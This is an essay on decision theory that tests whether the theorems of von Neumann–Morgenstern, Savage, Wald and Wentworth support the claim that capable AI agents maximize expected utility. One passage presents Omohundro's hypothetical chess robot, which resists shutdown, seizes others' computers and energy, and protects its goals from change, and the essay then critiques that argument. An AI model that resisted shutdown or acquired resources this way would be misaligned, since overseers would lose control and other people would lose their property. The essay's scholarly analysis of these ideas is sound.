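# Coherence and Selection Theorems Compared with Representation and Complete Class Theorems

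## The argument that capable agents maximize expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Its modern form dates from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the theory to predict how highly capable AI systems will behave before anyone has built them. The prediction is that such systems, whatever their design, will act as though they maximize expected utility. Its defenders cite theorems that differ considerably in what they assume and what they prove.

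### Preferences, lotteries and dominance

In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it takes X when offered both. An option can be a lottery, which gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome with probability 1.

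A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of an agent that values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Somebody offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, giving the agent one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the trade is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent trades. It would do so whatever the probabilities, because either prize is worth more than an apple. If tails gave only one plum, the probabilities would matter, because the agent could end up worse off.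 The expected utility would then be 1.25, so the agent would still trade, but if the chance of the orange fell below one third, it would do better to keep the apple.

Utilities have no meaning beyond the choices they describe, so doubling them all, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The agent doesn't have to compute anything either. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If no reallocation of his money would save more lives, then (leaving aside options too big for the budget) his spending fits some consistent price per life. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and never meets one in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. Robert may find the idea of such a price repugnant. Calling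 an agent "representable as an expected-utility maximizer" means that some utility function and some probabilities fit its choices, whatever goes on inside it.

The other basic notion is dominance. An option or strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that matters and worse in none. Yudkowsky's example is a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she hadn't traded, she would have 3 more apples and the same single orange. An observer can tell that she has done badly without deciding how many apples an orange is worth, as long as Alice prefers more apples to fewer.

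### The argument in three steps

The coherence argument joins the two notions:

1. By a theorem, an agent that is not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents are representable as expected-utility maximizers.

Step 1 requires a coherence theorem in the narrow sense. Some philosophers deny that anyone has proved one.

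The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build software that could improve itself. Von Neumann and his successors started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept, but Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, saw no obvious reason why an AI system with a complicated history should obey them. He thought a stronger argument was to show that breaking the axioms harms the agent, so he started instead from "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro claimed a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, and left the derivation to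 the appendix of a paper.

For step 2, Omohundro relied on external and internal pressure. Competitors exploit an agent's irrational habits, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the habits that circumstances expose. He recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car's shiny bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common where the bird's ancestors lived, males that ignored them would have left more offspring, but without them the weakness did no harm and persisted. He argued that a machine that inspects its own design can look for weaknesses that no situation has yet exposed, and has an incentive to repair them all.

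Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* defends step 2 more carefully, without relying on self-inspection. Paying for a taxi ride that ends where it began is a loss, and almost any process that improves a system will treat it as one. Programmers will fix the behaviour, reinforcement learning will train it away, and a fitness criterion will score it down, all without using decision theory. The article concludes that people will not be able to predict any specific and sizeable incoherence in an advanced agent, because any incoherence simple enough for a human to foresee would take the agent little computation to eliminate. This is a weaker claim than perfect coherence, which would take too much computation to achieve.

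The entry lists ways this could fail. The process that produces the agent might systematically overlook one kind of incoherence. Some incoherence might do no damage and so never be worth repairing. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. Arbital advises developers not to base a safety plan on advanced agents becoming coherent. Step 2 is thus a forecast about what optimization removes, which no theorem proves. Omohundro's bird suggests where the forecast is weakest. A training process that acts only on situations that occur in training is more like evolution than like a machine auditing itself, so it gives little reason to expect the system to be immune to a bizarre series of trades that did not occur in training.

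The conclusion matters in alignment because it could let a researcher say something about a future system's behaviour without knowing its architecture. Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as an example in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008. A robot that is switched off wins no more games, so any action that prevents this has a higher expected utility than letting it happen. Acquiring extra computers and energy also has high expected utility because they would help the robot win more games, even if they currently belong to someone else. Changing its utility function would lead it to pursue something other than chess, so the change has low expected utility by its present function. In a related paper, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them.

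The theorem does not by itself imply these consequences. Omohundro moved from agents that behave *as if* they maximize expected utility to agents that hold an explicit utility function and guard it. His separate reason for the second claim was that a system planning to rewrite itself should first get clear about its present goals. That may be right, but it is a point about self-modification and does not follow from any result about dominated strategies. The link from coherence to goal-directedness, meaning the consistent pursuit of certain favoured outcomes, is also doubtful. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a version of it against the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Shah's central observation, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* repeats, is that any history of behaviour fits a utility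 function that ranks that history highest.

### What people cite for the first step

Step 1 needs a theorem, and authors have offered results of quite different logical form.

A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described numerically. The standard example is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the theorem's axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not involve dominance. It implies that no such function exists for an agent that breaks an axiom, but it does not establish whether the agent loses anything as a result.

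A complete class theorem does begin with dominance. In Arbital's summary, the original theorem, by the statistician Abraham Wald, assumes a set of possible worlds, observations that rule some of them out, and a numerical utility for every outcome. Any strategy that no other strategy dominates can then be viewed as starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible worlds before any observation, and updating it by Bayes' rule. This is much closer to what step 1 requires. But because the theorem assumes the utilities and derives only the probabilities, it gives no reason to believe that an agent has a utility function.

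Each exploitation argument is meant to show that an agent who violates a particular axiom can be led into a sure loss. In Yudkowsky's example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then trades for onion and then for mushroom at no charge, and ends up with what he started with, less a penny. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. It works only if the diner judges each offer by itself, instead of foreseeing where the series leads and refusing the first trade. The example also concerns only one axiom, transitivity, which rules out cycles of this kind. Reaching expected utility by this route requires a successful argument for every axiom, as well as the representation theorem to get from the axioms to a utility function.

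In a footnote, Yudkowsky described his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs that a mathematician would accept. As far as he understood, the "real argument" was Wald's theorem, which he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. His case rested largely on the fact that many separate results point towards probabilities and utilities, while no rival framework has comparable support. That is a reasonable ground for taking expected utility seriously as a default, but it does not establish step 1, because each theorem still depends on its own premises and combining them does not remove that dependence.

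Loose vocabulary has helped to hide the differences. Arbital defines coherence theorems broadly, as theorems that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It also includes theorems with no penalty, which show that if an agent's decisions or beliefs have certain properties, they can be mapped onto a certain mathematical structure. It lists the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alongside Wald's.

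### Wentworth's selection theorems

The remaining kind of result, the selection theorem, is the newest, at least in name. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) set out a research programme for learning what agents are like by studying what produces them. He defines a selection theorem as a result about which "agent type signatures" a selection process will favour across a wide range of environments. The process may be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model, or a market in which unprofitable firms close.

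In programming, a function's type signature specifies the types of its inputs and output. Wentworth extends the term to cover three questions about an agent. The first, representation, is what the agent's high-level components are and which mathematical objects can represent them, for instance whether a goal is a utility function or something else. The second, interfaces, is which inputs and outputs connect the components to each other and to the environment. The third, embedding, is how this abstract description relates to the physical or computational system that implements it. A typical theorem assumes part of the answer and derives another part.

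Wentworth's worked example is the coherence theorems, which he reads as showing that any non-dominated strategy is equivalent to maximizing Bayesian expected utility. They represent the agent with a utility function and a probability distribution. Both take as input the outcomes of bets, which the environment specifies beforehand. The agent receives observations and outputs actions. The embedding relates this representation to the underlying system only by "behavioral equivalence", so two agents that make the same choices count as the same, whatever their internal mechanisms. Wentworth thought neither the assumptions nor the resulting type signature was quite right for real agents, and he wanted better theorems.

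Wentworth's list therefore included the older results from the start, although they do not mention evolution, training or competition. He wrote that a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection"; it may state a general property of optimal strategies and leave readers to infer the rest. If one strategy dominates another, we expect the better one to win out, other things being equal. *Some existing selection theorems* (Wentworth, 2021), a companion post published two days later, gives the conditions for this inference. The range of strategies must be rich enough, the selection process must be able to find the dominating ones, and the theorem's assumptions must fit the process. Those assumptions often include a resource that works like money and an agent without relevant internal state. The inference resembles step 2 of the coherence argument, with a selection process in place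 of the capable agent.

The companion post also lists less familiar results. The Kelly criterion, a rule for staking part of one's wealth on each of a series of bets, identifies the bettors whose wealth grows fastest in the long run. Wentworth describes it as "specifically about selection", since it gives no reason why anyone should want to bet that way. The Gooder Regulator theorem, his repair of an older result from cybernetics, concerns a system's internal structure rather than its choices between lotteries. Under the theorem's assumptions, a system that performs as well as possible while storing as little information as possible contains a model equivalent to a Bayesian probability distribution over the states of its environment.

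The programme appealed to people who wanted results that would still hold as designs changed. In a review beneath Wentworth's post, DragonGod compared the programme to the theory of sorting algorithms. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of elements needs, in the worst case, at least a number of steps proportional to n log n, whatever the hardware or programming language. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category, since base language models are powerful and do not obviously fit it.

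Wentworth's list therefore leaves open whether selection theorems restate the older results or answer a different question. A selection theorem may be a dominance result combined with a claim about search, in which case it has all the gaps of the older theorems and one more. Alternatively, the newer theorems, which start from how well a system performs and derive something about what it contains, may never have been about the consistency of preferences.

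## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that utility could be a number. Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only an order of preference. If somebody takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, but 100, 0 and −8 fit them just as well. The two scales can rank gambles differently, so expected utility would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook chapter *Preference*, credits Frank Ramsey with solving this problem in 1926 by recognizing that choices between gambles reveal more than choices between sure things. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

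### The four axioms

Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, so that a list of their probabilities describes a lottery completely. For any two lotteries L and N, the mixture αL + (1 − α)N runs L with probability α and N otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes. If L has probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and N has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the mixture with α = 0.6 has probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

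Write L ≽ M if the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M if it finds them exactly equally good. The axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N.
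- **Continuity.** No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to be outweighed. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N.

Textbooks differ in which assumptions they state as axioms. Schwarz adds a fifth axiom, reduction, under which the agent is indifferent between a two-stage lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Defining a mixture by its overall probabilities, as above, has the same effect. Either way, the theorem doesn't cover someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw, unless the suspense is counted as part of the outcome. Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) includes an axiom that a higher chance of the better prize is better. In the version used here, this follows from independence.

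Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original list of axioms does not include independence, now the most disputed of the four. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995, *Independence Condition for Preferences*), its absence caused great confusion until the economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had treated equally good lotteries as the same object, so they could swap one for another inside a mixture without stating an axiom that allowed it. John Nash and Jacob Marschak were the first to state the condition (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*).

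### The theorem and its proof

An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The utility function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Some authors state only that the axioms imply such a function, but *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also includes the converse, so an agent that violates any axiom has no such function.

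The proof constructs the utility function u. In Li's example, the outcomes are three holidays: Paris (A), Rome (B) and a remote village (C). By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank the outcomes, and because there are finitely many, the ranking has a top and a bottom. Suppose the agent ranks Paris first and the village last. (If it found them equally good, it would be indifferent between all lotteries, and u could be any constant.) Let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

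The next step is to show that the agent prefers a larger chance of Paris to a smaller one when the village is the alternative. For example, a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Paris and one with a 0.5 chance have in common a 0.5 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of the village. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, where the first gives Paris and the second gives the village. By independence, the common part makes no difference, so the agent prefers the first lottery. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

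Continuity then places Rome on the scale. As the chance of Paris rises from 0 to 1, the agent goes from preferring Rome to preferring the lottery. Since a larger chance of Paris is always better, there is a threshold t above which the agent always prefers the lottery and below which it never does. At t itself the agent must be indifferent, because completeness leaves only two other possibilities and continuity rules out both. If the agent preferred the lottery at t, it would still prefer it at a slightly smaller chance of Paris, but it never prefers the lottery below t. If it preferred Rome at t, it would still prefer Rome at a slightly larger chance, but it always prefers the lottery above t.

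Say the threshold is 0.7:

B ~ 0.7A + 0.3C, so u(B) = 0.7.

The agent prefers Rome to an even lottery over Paris and the village, because Rome is as good as a 0.7 chance of Paris and the even lottery gives only a 0.5 chance.

The last step extends the scale from outcomes to lotteries. Take a lottery with a 0.2 chance of Paris, 0.5 of Rome and 0.3 of the village. By independence, the agent is indifferent if someone replaces Rome inside this lottery with the 0.7/0.3 lottery that it finds equally good. The new lottery contains only Paris and the village, and its chance of Paris is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The expected utility of the original lottery is the same number:

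0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

The agent prefers this lottery to the even one, and prefers Rome to both. With more outcomes, we again replace each intermediate outcome with its equivalent lottery over the best and worst outcomes, then add up the chances of the best. For any lottery L, this total chance is EU(L). Since the agent always prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

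The converse is easier to prove. If an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. The expected utility of a mixture is the average αEU(L) + (1 − α)EU(N). Independence holds because mixing L and M with the same N multiplies the gap between their expected utilities by α, which can't reverse it. Continuity holds because the average moves smoothly between EU(L) and EU(N) as α changes. For example, the agent prefers a 0.8 chance of Paris to Rome, and Rome to a 0.6 chance of Paris.

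Li wrote a version of the first half of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. The computer doesn't check whether the axioms are the intended ones, and Li's continuity axiom is stronger than the standard one. It applies whenever L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, while the standard axiom applies only when L ≻ M ≻ N. If M is the same lottery as L, Li's axiom implies that the agent strictly prefers some mixture of L and N to L. But independence implies that the agent strictly prefers L to every such mixture. As printed, then, Li's axioms hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. The proof above uses the standard axiom, which avoids this contradiction.

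### What the numbers mean

The uniqueness clause follows from the same construction. Suppose that another function v also represents the agent's preferences. Since the agent finds Rome exactly as good as the 0.7 lottery,

v(B) = 0.7v(A) + 0.3v(C) = v(C) + 0.7 × (v(A) − v(C)).

Once v has values for the best and worst outcomes, the rest follow. In general v = au + b, where a = v(A) − v(C) is positive and b = v(C). With 5 for Paris and 1 for the village, Rome must get 3.8. (Li prints 3.5, which is a slip. It would make Rome as good as a 0.625 chance of Paris and so describe a different agent.)

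Schwarz compares utility with temperature. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different units and zeros, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. Similarly, calling Paris twice as good as Rome is meaningless, but on every permitted utility scale the difference between the village and Rome is 7/3 of the difference between Rome and Paris. This is more than the ordinalists thought choices could reveal. Squaring the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which preserves the order of the holidays but ranks the even lottery between Paris and the village above Rome.

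The zero and unit of each agent's utility scale can be chosen independently, so the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. It also doesn't separate how much an agent likes an outcome from the agent's attitude to risk. The utility of 0.7 for Rome might come from someone who likes Rome nearly as much as Paris, or from someone who likes it only moderately but hates to gamble on a holiday. Both have the same preferences and therefore the same utility function.

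Utility is therefore a summary of preferences, and the theorem gives no reason to treat it as a quantity inside the agent that produces them. Rome's utility is 0.7 because of what the agent prefers, so that number can't explain why the agent prefers Rome to the even lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Schwarz breaks the usual argument that a rational agent ought to maximize expected utility into three premises. The first is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, the second is the theorem, and the third is that the function u is the agent's *true* utility function, meaning how strongly it really wants things. The theorem doesn't support the first or the third.

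### Which axiom does which work

Completeness and transitivity put everything on one line. An agent whose preferences run in a circle can't have a utility function, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round. Without completeness, the search for Rome's place on the scale might end in a range. The agent might have no preference between Rome and the lottery at any chance of Paris from 0.6 to 0.8, without finding them exactly equally good, and a single number could not express this. (A later section takes up what can represent such an agent.)

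Continuity guarantees that one number per outcome is enough to represent an agent's preferences. An agent violates continuity if it compares any two lotteries first by the chance of death, and considers money only if those chances are equal. Such an agent prefers two dollars to one and one dollar to death, but it would not give up a sure dollar for a gamble on two dollars that carried any chance of death, however small. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But an expected-utility maximizer with the same ranking of outcomes would accept the gamble if the risk of death were small enough, so no utility function can represent this agent's preferences.

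Independence explains why the agent takes an *average*. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can still have a numerical representation, but the value of a lottery need not be the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Economists have developed several theories of this sort, largely because people's actual choices violate independence. The best-known case is due to the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In the usual dollar version, people make two choices:

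| | Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | 1B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Second choice | 2A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| | 2B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose 1A, the certain million, and then 2B, where the chance of winning is low anyway and the larger prize seems worth the extra 1 per cent risk. No utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Choosing 1A means u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), so 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m). Choosing 2B means the reverse, 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

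To see why this violates independence, let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Option 1A combines a 0.11 chance of $1 million with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, and 1B combines a 0.11 chance of G with the same 0.89 chance. Options 2A and 2B are the same except that the 0.89 chance yields nothing. By independence, the shared 0.89 chance should not affect either choice, so anyone who prefers a sure $1 million to G should choose 1A and 2A, and anyone who prefers G should choose 1B and 2B.

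The Allais choices show that the theorem's axioms do not describe everyone's preferences. The theorem does not establish whether these choices are irrational. It implies only that a person who chooses 1A and 2B, and values nothing beyond the prizes, has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves out

One reply to Allais is that the outcomes in the table are too coarse. Leaving with nothing after turning down a sure million may feel much worse than leaving with nothing after a long shot. If these are two different outcomes, a utility function can fit both choices. The theorem assumes a fixed set of outcomes but doesn't specify how to choose it.

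Schwarz borrows a similar case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because refusing the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences are cyclic if there are only three outcomes, but not if staying home after refusing the mountains counts as a separate outcome. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), notes that if anyone may subdivide outcomes without restriction, no series of choices can violate the axioms. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That may be a good rule, but it relies on a view about what it is rational to care about, which is not part of the theorem.

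The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. The agent knows that Paris has a 0.7 chance and acts on that figure. The theorem doesn't cover an agent betting on a horse race without stated odds. That case needs a theorem like Savage's, which derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences.

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single moment. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), stresses that these preferences are also hypothetical. The outcomes exclude one another, so nobody can watch an agent take one lottery, receive its prize, and then choose again from the same starting point. Someone who has just won a million dollars may care less about further prizes, and the theorem does not require her earlier and later preferences to match. The claim that an AI system will behave consistently over months therefore needs a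 further argument.

The theorem and its proof don't involve loss or exploitation. Gustafsson therefore starts from the fact that the axioms entail expected utility and spends his book looking for a money pump against violations of each axiom. For continuity, he finds only "almost a money-pump argument". The theorem also doesn't involve training, competition or the agent's internal structure.

Even so, the theorem is still called a coherence theorem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a September 2026 survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, introduces it as "the classical coherence theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern". He states it in the usual way, with the four axioms implying a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero. He offers such theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility, and after stating this one he gives two more. The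 first is that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way round a cycle, so competition "may" select for agents that look like maximizers. This is a separate premise, and the example covers only one of the four axioms. The second is that developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning on a numerical reward. This doesn't depend on the theorem either, and he warns in a footnote that the trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own utility function.

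The word "coherence" thus adds nothing to what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. It suggests that agents outside the theorem's scope have a defect that will leave them worse off, but step 1 of the coherence argument requires a theorem to prove that claim.

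## Savage's theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers an agent that already knows the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He built on the work of Bruno de Finetti, who from the 1920s had treated probability as a matter of consistent betting. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), de Finetti's approach takes the value of money for granted and derives only the probabilities.

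### States, outcomes and acts

Savage's example is an omelet. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he volunteers to finish the job. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. He has three options:

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
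| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The columns of the table are states. A state describes the world and leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. The entries are outcomes (Savage's word is "consequences"), which can include anything that might happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so each row is an act. An event is a set of states.

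If the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet, he can split each column in two. To plan for a ruined omelet, he can replace "break it into the bowl" with several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined. In this way Savage turned a chain of decisions into the choice of a single plan. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to take this as far as choosing one plan for a whole life. In practice people consider a small world, tailored to the problem. Savage knew of no precise rule for selecting one, so the theorem applies only after someone has drawn up the table.

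### The seven postulates

Savage's postulates concern an agent's preferences between acts:

- **P1.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **P2.** If two acts have the same outcomes as each other outside some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- **P3.** If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it still does so given any event that it does not regard as virtually impossible.
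- **P4.** If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do so whatever the prize.
- **P5.** The agent prefers some outcome to some other.
- **P6.** Suppose the agent prefers one act to another, and take any outcome, however good or bad. Somebody could divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that putting this outcome in place of an act's own outcomes on any one of them would not change the preference.
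- **P7.** If the agent finds an act at least as good as every outcome that another act might yield, it finds the first act at least as good as the second. The same holds with "at least as bad", and given any event.

Savage motivated P2 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. He did not adopt it as a postulate, because it refers to what the man would do if he *knew* something, and the framework has no term for knowledge. P2 refers only to acts. Many writers now call P2 the "sure-thing principle", but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage's informal principle motivates P3 as well.

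P2 also lets us define preference given an event. The agent prefers act f to act g given event B if it prefers f to g after we change them outside B so that they agree there. P2 ensures that the preference is the same whichever change we choose.

P3 and P4 keep the agent's tastes separate from the state of the world. Savage considered an apparent counterexample to P3, in which someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replied that buying a bathing suit is an act, whereas the outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Learning where the picnic is does not change which of those experiences she prefers.

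Savage meant the postulates as a standard for the reader's own decisions. He did not argue that people who violate them will lose anything. He imagined a person who rejects the postulates because they conflict with his tastes, and admitted, "I don't see how I could really controvert him." He could answer only with his own experience. When he noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and he found it easy to reverse one of them. So his theorem is a representation theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

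### From bets to probabilities and utilities

If an agent's preferences satisfy the postulates, the agent ranks acts by expected utility under a probability function P and a utility function u. P is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of scale and zero.

The construction starts with simple bets, such as one offered to a man holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones in any case, so only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, then by Savage's definition he considers the brown egg more likely to be good. By P4, he would make the same choice for any other prize, and P5 ensures there is some prize worth having. Bets of this kind rank all events from least to most probable.

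Next we show that this ranking behaves like probability. The main requirement is that adding the same non-overlapping event to two events doesn't change how they rank. Suppose D overlaps with neither A nor B, and compare a bet on "A or D" with a bet on "B or D". Both pay the prize if D happens. By P2, we can change this shared outcome from the prize to nothing without affecting the agent's preference, which leaves a bet on A and a bet on B. So "A or D" is more probable than "B or D" exactly when A is more probable than B.

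Savage reports a 1959 result by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg that, with finitely many states, a ranking can satisfy all these conditions without matching any probability function. P6 rules out such rankings by requiring events of arbitrarily small probability. Savage thought this easy to accept, because anybody can imagine tossing a coin, fair or not, so many times that each particular sequence of heads and tails has negligible probability. From P6 he proved that the agent can split any event into two equally probable parts, split those parts again, and so on.

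After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 events, each with probability 1/1,024. Suppose the agent would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any 307 of them together, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain. Then the probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. Further splitting gives narrower and narrower intervals, and only one number lies in all of them.

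Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many outcomes amounts to a lottery. Savage showed that the agent is indifferent between two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Its preferences over these lotteries satisfy the axioms of the previous section, with P2 supplying independence and P6 continuity, so the utility function follows as it did there. For the omelet, suppose the utilities are 10 for a six-egg omelet, 9 if there is also a saucer to wash, 7 for a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and 0 for no omelet. If p is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility 10p, and breaking it into the saucer has expected utility 9p + 7(1 − p). The bowl is better only if p is greater than 7/8.

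P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Together with the rest of Savage's framework, it also implies that every agent's utility is bounded. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, traces this to the assumption that every function from states to outcomes is an act. If utilities had no upper limit, some act would yield utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total would be infinite.

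The agent's preferences conditional on B also follow expected utility, with probabilities P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B). So if the agent makes a plan and sticks to it, then after observing B it will act as though it had updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that conflict with P2. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, and people make two choices:

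| | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1A | $100 | Nothing | Nothing |
| | 1B | Nothing | $100 | Nothing |
| Second choice | 2A | $100 | Nothing | $100 |
| | 2B | Nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose 1A and 2B. They know that 1A wins with probability 1/3 and 2B with probability 2/3, whereas the chances of winning with 1B and 2A depend on the unknown proportion.

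Within each pair, the two bets have the same outcome if the ball is yellow, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. By P2 this difference between the pairs should not matter, so a person who chooses 1A should also choose 2A. No probabilities fit the common pattern of choosing 1A and 2B either. Choosing 1A over 1B means that red is more probable than black. Choosing 2B over 2A means that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", so black is more probable than red.

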